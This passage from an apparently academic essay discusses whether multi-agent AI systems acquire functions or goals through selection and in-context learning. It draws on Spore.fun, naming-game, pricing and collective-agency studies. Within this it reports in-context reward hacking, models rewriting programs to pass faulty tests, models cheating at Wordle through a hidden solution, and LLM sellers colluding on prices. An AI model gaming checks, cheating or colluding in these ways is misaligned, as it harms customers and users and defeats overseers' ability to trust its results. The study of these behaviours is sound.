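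Speculators bought large amounts of Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as the tokens appeared. The agents had hardly done anything yet, so their conduct can't explain this success. Hu and Rong conclude that hype influenced the agents' fortunes more than any trait in their code.

The decline in children per agent also suggests that market sentiment was decisive. The second generation averaged three children per agent, the third two-thirds of a child, the fourth a quarter, and the fifth none. If agents had inherited what made their parents successful, we might expect their success to hold steady or rise. The steep fall looks more like the end of a speculative craze. Harmful random changes could also have contributed, and with so few agents, much of the fall could be due to chance.

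The developers also intervened. A new token starts out cheap and becomes more expensive as people buy it. Traders called snipers watched the public wallets that paid for launches and bought up the cheap supply the moment a token appeared, which ruined the first launches. The developers then spread the next launch over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained, so for the third generation the developers had the agent test candidate tokens and announce one only when the early buying looked natural. Hu and Rong call this an arms race, but on the agents' side people saw a problem and wrote a solution, which in Cohen's terms is a purposive elaboration. The developers also kept a switch that could end any agent, and X could suspend an agent's account.

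The reason the original agent outlived its descendants is unclear. Hu and Rong collected 17,214 of its posts from January to April 2025, and about 95% were replies to other accounts, so it sought attention. They don't give these figures for the agents that died, which may have posted just as much. The original agent also had the project's name and the publicity of being first.

The rules may also have favored the surviving agent. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), a dead agent's remaining assets go back to its parent, whereas Hu and Rong say they go to a common treasury. If the first account is right, some of the money in the surviving agent's wallet could have come from its failed children.

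### Rivals, causes, speed and groups

Thirteen agents failed, but they probably did not lose to one another. Each had to reach the same fixed value, as in the version of the software company example where the company shuts down any team with more than 20 complaints. The agents may still have competed for the same speculators' money. Successful agents also left copies, so the process involved more than some agents outlasting others, as rocks on a beach do.

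A better experiment could show which effect decided the outcome. Researchers could launch agents in pairs, at the same moment and with the same publicity, and let only one of each pair post on X. If the silent agents' tokens did equally well, posting would not explain survival. The experiment would have to use volunteers and play money, since Spore.fun's buyers were real people and some of them presumably lost their savings.

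The feedback loop was fast, because an agent could live and reproduce within hours, but conditions changed at least as fast. Snipers changed tactics, the developers altered the launch procedure between generations, and X introduced a new policy against inauthentic accounts in April 2025. A setting that helped in one generation might have been useless in the next.

The descendants of Adam and Eve are the most obvious place to look for selection among groups. The two agents began with identical code, but after about two weeks Adam posted that he wanted no human involvement in his children's design, while Eve welcomed it. Marvin Tong, who led the project, then wrote separate rules for the two families. Adam's descendants would launch without protection from snipers, in the hope of a few spectacular successes. Eve's would accept proposals from the public and keep part of their money in reserve.

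This produced two rival kinds of family, but each is a line of descent, not a team whose members work together. Hu and Rong don't report that either family outlasted the other. The difference between the families came from Adam and Eve's separate memories and from chance, since the two had the same inherited settings. It could reach their descendants only because Tong turned it into rules. So Spore.fun gives no evidence of selection between groups of agents, and little evidence that any habit of a single agent survived because of its effects.

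### Experiments since Spore.fun

*Conversable Complexity* (2026) stresses that selection in Spore.fun comes from markets, online attention and interaction with people rather than a benchmark chosen in advance. This makes selection more realistic than in searches where a program scores every design, but it also makes it much harder to find out what the agents were selected for.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) argue that agents with memory, network access and the means to pay can now live outside worlds that researchers design. Their prototype combines a language model with separate processes for memory, perception and evaluation, and with what they call a budget-based metabolism. The processes run side by side and depend on one another, much like the parts of the self-maintaining systems that Mossio and colleagues describe. This mutual dependence could explain why the processes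 keep running. But on the stricter view that a function requires selection, the processes would have no functions unless rival arrangements had run out of money and disappeared.

The agent in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) runs on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Its metabolism only consumes resources, and the paper leaves reproduction and open-ended mutation unsolved. The agent therefore lacks both the profits and the copying that Nelson and Winter's kind of selection needs.

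A market could in principle select groups of agents. Suppose each of the ten software teams sold its repairs directly to customers, paid for its own computing from a shared account, and used its profits to start copies of itself. A team that ran out of money would shut down, so every agent's survival would depend on its team's earnings. Double-checking would spread if customers noticed the difference and paid for it. But if customers paid for each repair and couldn't tell good work from bad, a team might earn more by leaving a small fault and charging to fix it later. That habit could spread by the same loop, and its function would be to bring in repeat business.

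## Adaptation within a run

A team of agents can also change its habits while it works, without a manager, a customer or a training program. The agents' weights stay fixed, but the text they read before they act changes.

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Each time, it writes on the basis of its weights and its context, which is the text in front of it: instructions, notes, and the output of its tools. An agent can therefore adapt to its results only if something writes them down. The loop has four steps:

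1. The agent acts.
2. The agent, or the program that runs it, records the action and its result.
3. The agent reads the record.
4. The agent acts again, and the new result joins the record.

In the original example of the ten software teams, Monday's success might have no influence on Tuesday, because the second agent might not know what its rerun had achieved. A notes file can connect the two days. If the agent writes on Monday that a rerun caught a fault and reads this on Tuesday, the benefit can help preserve the habit of rerunning.

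*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes the record formally:

$$C_t = (\phi(\tau_1, r_1), \ldots, \phi(\tau_{t-1}, r_{t-1}))$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the agent's $i$-th attempt, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\phi$ is the rule that turns the two into text. On attempt $t$ the agent behaves according to $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, C_t)$, where $q$ is the task and $\theta$ is the weights. Although $\theta$ never changes, $C_t$ grows with every attempt, so the behavior can change. The choice of $\phi$ matters because notes that mention each rerun but leave out what it found would preserve the habit of rerunning without letting the agent use the results.

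### Copying the record or learning from it

Tuesday's agent might rerun the tests because the notes record a success, or just because they mention a rerun, since language models tend to continue the patterns they read. The benefit explains the habit only in the first case.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement or imitation is the stronger process within a run. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave a model a numerical score after each answer, then asked again with all the earlier answers and scores in its context. The answers improved as the record grew, even when the model scored itself, and the researchers regard this as a form of reinforcement learning. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* argues that such a process is closer to picking up a pattern from examples.

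The software company could edit its agents' notes to find out whether they rerun tests because of the results or because they are copying. Half the teams, chosen at random, would read that ten reruns had caught four faults, and the rest would read that ten reruns had caught none. If both halves kept rerunning tests equally often, the agents would be copying. If the first half reran tests more often, the results would be affecting what the agents do.

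An agent might read that reruns catch faults and conclude that it should rerun the tests. Elster would explain this by the agent's intentions, while Van Parijs would still count it as reinforcement.

### When the record leaves something out

In 2024, Pan and colleagues showed how this loop can go wrong. A language model wrote social media posts and revised them using feedback to attract more engagement. The posts became more engaging but also more harmful. This is in-context reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in an undesirable way without any change to its weights. The harm was a by-product, like the wrong answers in the simulated market that rewarded short answers. The experiment involved a single model rather than a group, and the feedback concerned only that model's output.

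*COBALT* (2026) studied models that write a program, read the results of some tests, and then revise the program. When the researchers made some of the tests wrong, even the latest models often changed their programs to pass the wrong tests. Training on examples with wrong tests reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with memory that carried over between games. The solution was hidden where a model could find it. Three of the five models cheated by using it, often only after several games of winning and losing. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

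This persistence has at least three possible explanations. The memory may record that cheating won, simply contain an example of cheating, or include the location of the solution. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by deleting the earlier cheating from the memory while keeping the location, or by marking the games won by cheating as losses.

### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied social conventions, which are habits that only a group can have. Their populations usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see both letters and the points from its last five encounters, but was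 not told that it belonged to a population.

With each of the four models tested, all the agents in a population ended up using the same letter. This happened by the fifteenth round for three of the models, and it also happened in populations of up to 200 agents. The nine other letters were real alternatives that the agents did not settle on.

The agents seem to have learned from their points. In tests with two letters, Q and M, the model Llama-3.1 kept its letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. But an agent that ignored the points and copied its partner's last letter would have done the same, because after a match both have the same letter. Longer histories suggest that the agents weren't only copying. After playing Q against a partner's M and then M against a partner's Q, the model chose M 55% of the time, whereas a pure copier would choose Q. The clearest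 test would be to reverse the payoffs so that matching loses points, in which case agents that still converged on a letter would be copying.

If the points do matter, the benefit of matching explains why there is a convention but not which letter it uses. Pettit's discussion of driving on the right has the same gap, as does Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa's. Here the choice of letter seems to come from the model itself. On their first encounter, agents chose Q and M about equally often. By the third, they chose M 56% of the time, because they responded differently to histories that were identical except that Q and M were swapped. More of the matches were then on M, which made agents still more likely to choose it.

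Ashery and colleagues also tested how resilient the conventions were by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In Llama-3.1 populations, a convention of using Q collapsed without any such agents. The benefit of matching is the same whichever letter agents use, so it can't explain these differences.

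The benefit to the whole population played no part, since no agent's record included it. Each agent responded only to its own encounters, like the walkers in Hayek's woods.

### Keeping prices high

Two sellers that both charge a high price earn more than two that compete, but each could usually earn even more by undercutting the other. Their joint benefit therefore doesn't keep the price high unless something deters each seller from cutting it.

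Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, looked for a deterrent to price cuts in programs that learn prices by trial and error. Each program kept revising a table that estimated the long-run profit from every price in every situation. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for one round. Its rival cut its price too, and both returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment followed by renewed cooperation.

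Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same pattern. But when they forced one program to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival still cut its own price in 960 pairs. In nine out of ten pairs, the two programs reach the same prices from any starting point, so they would return to those prices after any disturbance. The programs in each pair had also adapted to each other. Their prices were about 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit. When the researchers matched programs from different pairs and stopped them from learning, this figure fell to 13%.

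A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, so the partner's response does deter that move. But the best longer plan for exploiting the partner would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average, and the programs never tried such plans. The most profitable alternative to high prices therefore didn't fail, so its failure can't help explain why high prices lasted.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) replaced the tables with text. Two sellers running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Before each round, a seller read the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and plans and insights it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices were above the competitive level with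 both, but were higher when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they pointed out that lower prices increase sales. In a February 2026 repetition with the warning, GPT-5.2 charged an average of 1.79, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92.

When the researchers rewound a run and replaced a seller's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the seller's price rose by 0.039. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. So the notes affect the price, but the experiment doesn't show that past profits led the sellers to write them.

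Fish and colleagues also found that sellers tended to lower their prices after a rival did, as they would if they were punishing it. But Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that a seller concerned only with its current profit would also match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut. To detect punishment, they copied a running market, forced a price cut in the copy, and compared it with the original, using the same random numbers in both. Of nine setups with untrained language models, they judged that only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, matching a 10% cut in full. Qwen3-32B also responded more strongly than a seller concerned only with its current profit would, but it did the same when only the current round counted. GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't clearly above the competitive level. Other models wrote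 about price wars but didn't retaliate.

Two markets can look the same but have different explanations. Tran and Yu trained one small model against a seller that always copied its last price, and another against a seller that often undercut it. Each model, paired with a copy of itself, then charged about twice its cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The first did not respond when the other seller cut its price by 10%, so the high price persisted even though either seller could have gained by cutting. The second matched the cut and made it unprofitable, but only in four of nine training runs. In those four, a seller's own payoff gave it a reason not to make a cut of that size.

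Sellers sometimes keep a high price that benefits none of them. In Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), four sellers running on inexpensive language models set prices for 200 rounds. Every seller running on Gemini opened at 3.00. In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed there, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The sellers described this as a stable cooperative outcome. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 2.00 alone would have earned about 14 times as much. Neither the group's benefit nor any seller's own payoff can explain why the price lasted. The sellers may have just repeated the price they saw.

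In markets with several models, Gemini sellers tended to push prices up, but they earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that priced slightly below them. Once prices had settled, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price only 22% of the time. Nothing within a run removes a seller for earning less than its rivals. An operator that copied the highest earner after each run would soon have no Gemini sellers, and prices might then fall.

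Changing the payoffs is a more direct test of whether results matter. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found weaker effects. With the instructions that had produced the higher prices, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. A warning in the instructions reduced prices somewhat. Prices fell close to the competitive level when sellers were charged the damages they could expect to pay if a regulator caught them. This suggests the sellers were responding to their own profits, although a seller that knew about the charge could have worked out in advance that high prices wouldn't pay.

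### One result for ten agents

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know how many others were playing or what they had guessed. If all ten respond to "too high" in the same way, the total can swing back and forth around the target, so it helps if some agents adjust more than others.

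Riedl wanted to know whether such a group is more than a collection of separate agents. His measure is synergy, the information that several agents provide jointly but not individually. One version is:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, adjusted for the target. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another. $S$ is the information the current error provides about the next error, minus the sum of what each guess provides alone. Suppose there are two agents, and the next error depends only on whether one guessed high and the other low. Neither guess alone predicts the next error, but the current error shows whether the guesses differed, so $S = 1 - 0 = 1$ bit. If the agents always make the same guess and it predicts the next error perfectly, the current error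 and each guess all provide 1 bit, so $S = 1 - 2 = -1$ bit.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. To check that the synergy wasn't due to chance, he compared the groups with shuffled versions of their own data. Some shuffles mixed up which agent made which guess, and others shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another. In one test, about 3.5% of groups differed significantly from their shuffled versions, which is less than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence for synergy therefore comes from the pooled groups, and it was strong with all three prompts.

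Only the third prompt produced groups in which a few agents' guesses reliably predicted the next error, but groups succeeded about equally often with each prompt. Neither synergy nor redundancy, the information that agents share, predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both, which fits the idea that a team needs different roles as well as a common aim.

The agents got feedback only on the group's total, so they could learn from the group's results but not from their individual ones. The game ended as soon as a group hit the target, so success could not have sustained the coordination by leading agents to repeat what had worked. At most, the feedback about errors shaped the agents' roles during the game. All three prompts came with the same kind of feedback, so the differences in coordination between them must have come from the wording. Researchers could test whether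 the feedback shaped the roles by giving some groups the messages from another group's game. If the same roles appeared, the group's own errors would not be responsible for them.

### What a reset destroys

If an operator clears an agent's context and deletes its notes, the agent loses everything it learned during the run but keeps its weights and instructions. If the software company did this to every team each night and the double-check still came back each morning, the record couldn't be what sustained it. The erratic tests or the model's training would explain it better.

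A group can keep a convention that one of its members has forgotten. In the naming game, an agent with an empty memory might choose a different letter from the rest of the group, but after a mismatch it would almost certainly switch to its partner's. The other agents would restore the convention because they still remembered it. If the experimenters wiped all 24 memories at once, the population would have to start again and might settle on a different letter.

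The length of the record also limits what the loop can respond to. The agents in the naming game remembered five encounters, while GPT-4 sellers saw 100 rounds. If a software team's notes cover only the past week, the agents face Elster's problem of benefits that arrive late, because the notes show the time spent rerunning tests but not the later drop in complaints. If the notes go back indefinitely, the agents may keep rerunning erratic tests after the engineers have fixed them, because the notes still list the faults that reruns used to catch.

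Habits learned this way normally end with the run. But when the company replaces a failing team with a copy of a better one, it may also copy the notes file. A habit that one team learned from its own results can then spread because the company replaces teams based on their complaint records. The feedback loop that spreads the habit then acts on whole teams, even if the habit began with one agent's note about one fault.

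## Whether a function amounts to a goal

If the company keeps copying its best teams, the double-check can acquire the function of reducing faults even though nothing in those teams aims to reduce them. The second agent may rerun tests only because its notes mention reruns, and may continue after reruns have stopped catching anything. Similarly, Butlin (2022) writes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a heart can perform its biological function better or worse, yet it is not an agent.

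A system with a goal would change its behavior to reach the same outcome if circumstances changed. Suppose an update to the test program meant that reruns could no longer catch faults. A team with the goal of reducing faults would notice this, or learn of it from the engineers, and try something else, such as reading the error logs. A team that only had the habit of asking for reruns would keep asking for them.

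A team can also have a goal before any of its habits has a function. A team that an engineer assembled this morning might look for every possible way to reduce faults, though selection has not yet acted on it.

### Prediction instead of history

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for agency that doesn't depend on a thing's history. As Christian List (2021) explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, we treat the thing as if it had beliefs and goals and work out what it would then do. If this makes its behavior "usefully and voluminously predictable", Dennett counts it as an agent. A volcano fails the test because physical laws predict its behavior better, but a firm that economists model as maximizing profit may pass.

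List regards successful prediction as good evidence of agency, but not as what makes something an agent. In his view, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both.

When we apply Dennett's test, the supposed goal has to rule out some behavior in advance. Otherwise, everything would count as an agent. If we suppose that a team is equally satisfied with every outcome, then anything it does is rational, but we have predicted nothing. We also learn little if we choose a goal afterwards to fit what the team did.

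A test for goals also has to rule out accidents. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, imagine a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. We could correctly predict the rock's effect by supposing that it wants to stop the water, but it would do nothing different in a wider pipe. A firm, by contrast, would change its prices if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behavior if that behavior had different effects.

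They illustrate this with a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left, whereas a mouse that simply liked going right would still choose right. If they also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, the mouse that has learned to get the cheese should choose right again.

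The same approach can distinguish a goal from a means to it. Suppose the software team's goal is few complaints, and the engineers make the number of complaints independent of faults. The team should then stop responding to changes that affect only faults. But if the engineers had never recorded complaints, reducing faults would have looked like the team's goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the investigator includes.

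### Restoring a habit and replacing it

The adaptation test resembles Pettit's idea of a loop on standby, since both concern what would happen after a change that may never occur. The engineers test for resilience by removing the double-check and seeing whether it returns. But to test for a goal, they leave it in place, make it useless, and see whether the team finds another way to reduce faults.

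A pattern can pass the first test and fail the second. The posts beside Pettit's rolling ball would push it back onto its old line even if someone had moved the target. Similarly, a manager might restore the double-check whenever a team dropped it, just because company rules require it. The habit would be very hard to get rid of, but nobody would be adjusting it to keep faults down.

Another manager might watch the complaints and order whatever seemed likely to reduce them. If reruns stopped working, the team and its manager together would adapt, but the agents might go on following orders without looking for an alternative themselves.

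### A pair that seeks what neither part seeks

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) apply the prediction view to groups. They treat a group as a collective agent when one can predict its behavior by assuming that its joint actions are rational and goal-directed. Their first example is the actor-critic method, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic's only objective is to predict the reward for each possible action accurately, and the actor's is to choose the action with the highest prediction, so neither has the objective of getting a high reward.

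Suppose the actor decides whether to rerun tests. Rerunning them produces a clean release 80% of the time, and skipping them does so 30% of the time. The company pays a bonus for 90% of clean releases and 20% of faulty ones. An accurate critic predicts a bonus with probability 0.76 after a rerun (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.41 after a skip, so the actor reruns the tests.

When the company swaps the two bonus rates, the critic's old predictions become wrong. It revises them to 0.34 for a rerun and 0.69 for a skip, and the actor starts skipping. Together they have followed the reward, but the critic would have done equally well by accurately predicting a low reward, and the actor would have kept rerunning if the critic's predictions had stayed the same.

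Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could describe the pair as a single agent that maximizes reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this description is correct for a one-step problem like this. The description matters because an analyst who examined the two parts separately could conclude that neither has an incentive to affect the quality of the release, although the pair does.

Their proof uses *causal abstraction*, a relation between a detailed model of the members and a simpler model of the group. Someone can change the members or their surroundings in the detailed model, see what happens, and then summarize the result. Or they can summarize the change first and see what the group model predicts. The group model is a valid abstraction if both routes give the same answer:

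$$P_M(\tau(V); y) = P_{M^*}(V^*; \omega(y))$$

- $M$ is the detailed model, with variables $V$, and $M^*$ is the group model, with variables $V^*$.
- $y$ is a change to the members or their surroundings.
- $\omega$ translates that change into a change in the group model.
- $\tau$ translates the members' results into results for the group.

The equation has to hold when nothing is changed and under every change that $\omega$ can translate. This is more demanding than fitting the group's past behavior, since a model could fit that behavior and still fail once someone swapped the bonuses.

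Members who all want the same thing don't necessarily form a collective agent. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 twice. But two separate agents that have both settled on 0 may stay there, because neither can gain by switching alone. The single-agent model leaves out this possibility and is therefore not a valid abstraction. It becomes valid if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. So a team trained on one shared score may not behave like a single agent that wants a high score.

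### Five countries and three ways to vote

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well the prediction view works for larger groups. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point and loses from the world's total. They lowered the value that citizens placed on polluting, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the pollution levels the votes would settle on.

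They then tried to predict those levels with a model that had only five agents, one for each country. Each country maximizes:

$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q^2$$

Here $q_c$ is the country's pollution, $Q$ is the world's total, and $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$ describe the country's preferences. Setting the derivative with respect to $q_c$ to zero gives:

$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c} Q$$

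A country that acts as one agent pollutes less when the world's total pollution is higher. A neural network learned from 1,000 sets of changes how the citizens' preferences affect $A_c/B_c$, and the researchers tested it on 500 new sets.

The study compared three voting rules. Under median voting, the middle vote decides. Under a random dictator, a lottery picks one citizen in each country, whose preferences decide the outcome. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, or VCG, asks all citizens what each outcome is worth to them and chooses the one with the greatest total value. It uses payments to give citizens a reason to answer honestly. In the usual version, a citizen whose vote changes the outcome pays what the others lose by it. Suppose high pollution is worth 30 dollars to one citizen, and low pollution is worth 20 and 5 dollars to two others. High pollution wins, and the first citizen pays 25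 dollars. If high pollution were worth only 20 dollars to that citizen, claiming 30 would still win the vote, but the citizen would pay 25 dollars for an outcome worth 20.

The baseline in this comparison always predicts the pollution levels from before any change in preferences:

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
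| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is mainly a check on the method. VCG maximizes the sum of the citizens' benefits, which has the same form as $U_c$, so a VCG country is an agent in this model. The remaining error comes from the network. The median voting result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it.

The failure with a random dictator is evidence against a *stable* national goal. In any one draw, each country behaves exactly like an agent, because it follows one citizen's preferences. But the next draw gives it different preferences, and the network has no information about who will win the lottery.

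The baseline is also easy to beat, since it assumes nobody reacts to anything. A network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents, might have done as well as the model. A better test would be to introduce a kind of change the network never saw in training, such as a sixth country joining. If the five countries have goals, the formula should predict how they respond. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation only as a proof of concept.

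### When the members cannot adapt

Sometimes it is possible to rule out a group goal from facts about the members. In Proposition 16, Jørgensen and colleagues show that a group is not a "non-trivial" agent if three conditions hold:

1. The group model is a valid abstraction, and every change that someone could make in it corresponds to some change in the detailed model.
2. The group model never merges different situations that the group's decision depends on.
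3. Each member's rule for acting is fixed, so that no change elsewhere in the system alters it.

A non-trivial agent is one whose rule for acting differs between at least two sets of circumstances. The conditions rule out such an agent at the group level. The third condition requires the members to respond to each situation in the same way under any two sets of circumstances. The group model keeps those situations separate under the second condition, so the group also responds to each of them in the same way. The first condition requires the group model to reproduce this for any circumstances it can represent, so its rule never changes.

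The second condition prevents a mistake that is easy to make with the software teams. Suppose the agents always rerun erratic tests and never rerun slow ones, but the engineers' model of the team puts both in a single category, "trouble with tests". In a month when 80% of the troublesome tests are erratic, the team reruns 80% of them. When the erratic share falls to 20%, the team reruns only 20%. In the model, the team seems to have changed its policy, although every agent has followed the same rule.

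A fixed rule can still produce varied behavior, as when a thermostat turns a heater on and off. Whether language-model agents have fixed rules depends partly on how the engineers describe them. If the description includes everything an agent reads, frozen weights give the agent a fixed rule for responding to that text. If the description leaves out the agents' notes, and the notes carry lessons from one task to the next, the agents' rule for handling a repair can change with the results. Proposition 16 is therefore most reassuring about agents that start every task afresh and have no way to learn that the effects of their actions have changed.

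### A history that produces goals

Butlin thinks that goals, like functions, come from a history, but a more specific kind. For a whole system to have a goal, its learning must be sensitive to how its actions change the situations it meets next, and must favor actions that lead to more reward over an entire episode.

He contrasts two well-known programs. AlexNet learned to sort images into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct labels. Its answers had no effect on which image came next, so Butlin says that it performs a function without pursuing a goal. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the score. A move that earns nothing may lead to a position where points are available, and DQN's learning rule can give that move credit. After each action, the rule adjusts an estimate in the direction of this error:

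$$R + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

- $R$ is the reward that the program has just received.
- $Q(s, a)$ is its estimate of the total reward that follows action $a$ in situation $s$.
- $Q(s', a')$ is its estimate for the best action in the next situation.
- $\gamma$ is a number that reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose releasing a repair immediately earns 5, while rerunning the tests earns nothing but leads to a situation worth 10. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the estimate for rerunning starts at zero, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. As the estimate rises toward 9, it exceeds the 5 earned by immediate release.

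By this standard, training on a single choice between checking and skipping gives the habit a function but the agent no goal, because the choice doesn't affect what the agent faces next. Training on the results of long tasks can produce goals. For Butlin, even a method that only records the total reward following each action in each situation can do so.

The company's copying of whole teams probably doesn't give the teams a goal. The managers know each team's total complaints, but they keep no record of which actions led to them. If they kept better records, the teams might have a goal, and it seems odd that a team's goals should depend on how detailed its managers' records are.

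### Where the two views disagree

The history view and the prediction view often agree, but not in these cases:

| Case | History view | Prediction view |
|---|---|---|
| The company copied a team because double-checking reduced faults, but the team would try nothing else if reruns stopped working | The habit has a function | The team has no goal of reducing faults |
| Reinforcement learning trained a team on long tasks, and developers then froze it | The team has a goal, on Butlin's account | It has no goal by itself if it can't adapt when its actions have new effects |
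| A program learned from labeled examples to copy everything a goal-seeking team does, including how it adapts | The program has no goal | The program has a goal |
| An exact duplicate of a goal-seeking team comes into existence by chance | The duplicate has no goal | The duplicate has a goal |
| A country has just adopted VCG voting, and no rival voting rule has ever lost out to it | The voting rule has no selected function | The country has a goal |

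Butlin accepts what the history view implies about the accidental duplicate, a version of the swampman example, in which a perfect copy of a person emerges from a swamp by chance. He also holds that a frozen system remains an agent, because agency depends on how the system came to produce its outputs.

We need the history to explain why the double-check exists, but not to predict what the team will do after tomorrow's update. The duplicate is as predictable as the original, despite its strange origin. Saying that a group wants something is usually a claim about what it will do. History is still useful evidence, because training on long tasks is a likely way to produce systems that adapt.

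### Judgments that belong to the group

A prediction about a group may succeed only because the members have the same goal. List does not treat every joint effort as the act of a group agent. If workers strike, or villagers cooperate to provide something they all need, he attributes the agency to the individuals. But he argues that social scientists can't explain the behavior of firms and states without treating them as agents, and that this provisionally justifies believing that they are.

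A group's judgment can also differ from its members' judgments. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that if a group is to be rational, its judgment on a proposition can't generally depend only on what its members judge about that same proposition. Suppose three agents agree to release a repair only if the tests are reliable and the repair has passed them:

| | Are the tests reliable? | Did the repair pass? | Release it? |
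|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent | Yes | No | No |
| Third agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To be consistent, the team must overrule the majority on at least one of these questions. If it votes on the conditions and derives the conclusion from the results, it will release a repair that two of its three members would hold back.

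The second agent could prevent this by falsely reporting that the tests are unreliable. The team would then hold back the repair, as most of its members want. So the procedure produces a distinct group judgment only if members report honestly. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, challenge the theory behind such arguments, partly because they don't think its axioms can naturally be read as descriptive.

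Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the team makes a judgment, not that it has a goal. A program could keep counting the votes the same way no matter how the repairs turned out. To have a goal, the team would also have to change what it does when its releases start to go wrong.

Some philosophers would still refuse to say that the team wants anything. According to Fourie (2026) in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Velasquez holds that only individuals with conscious minds literally have intentions, and that groups have only "as if" intentions. That may be right about wanting in the fullest sense, but our definition of a goal requires only that the team would adapt, whether or not it literally has intentions.

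### Whose goal it is

When an operator has shaped a team, the goal may belong to the operator. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater someone has altered so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will not adapt, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. They treat a frozen model and its training process the same way, and conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever creates them.

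The engineers can test for this in the software company by making reruns useless and pausing all replacement and retraining. If the team finds another way to reduce faults, the team has the goal of reducing them. If nothing changes until the managers resume copying, and teams that read the error logs then become more common, the adaptation comes from the company.

A goal that a company selected could also be the team's own. List compares the makers of an AI system with parents, who shape their children but are not the agents of what those children do as adults. In his view, a sufficiently autonomous system is an agent in its own right, however it came into being, though the people who design, authorize or operate it still bear some responsibility.

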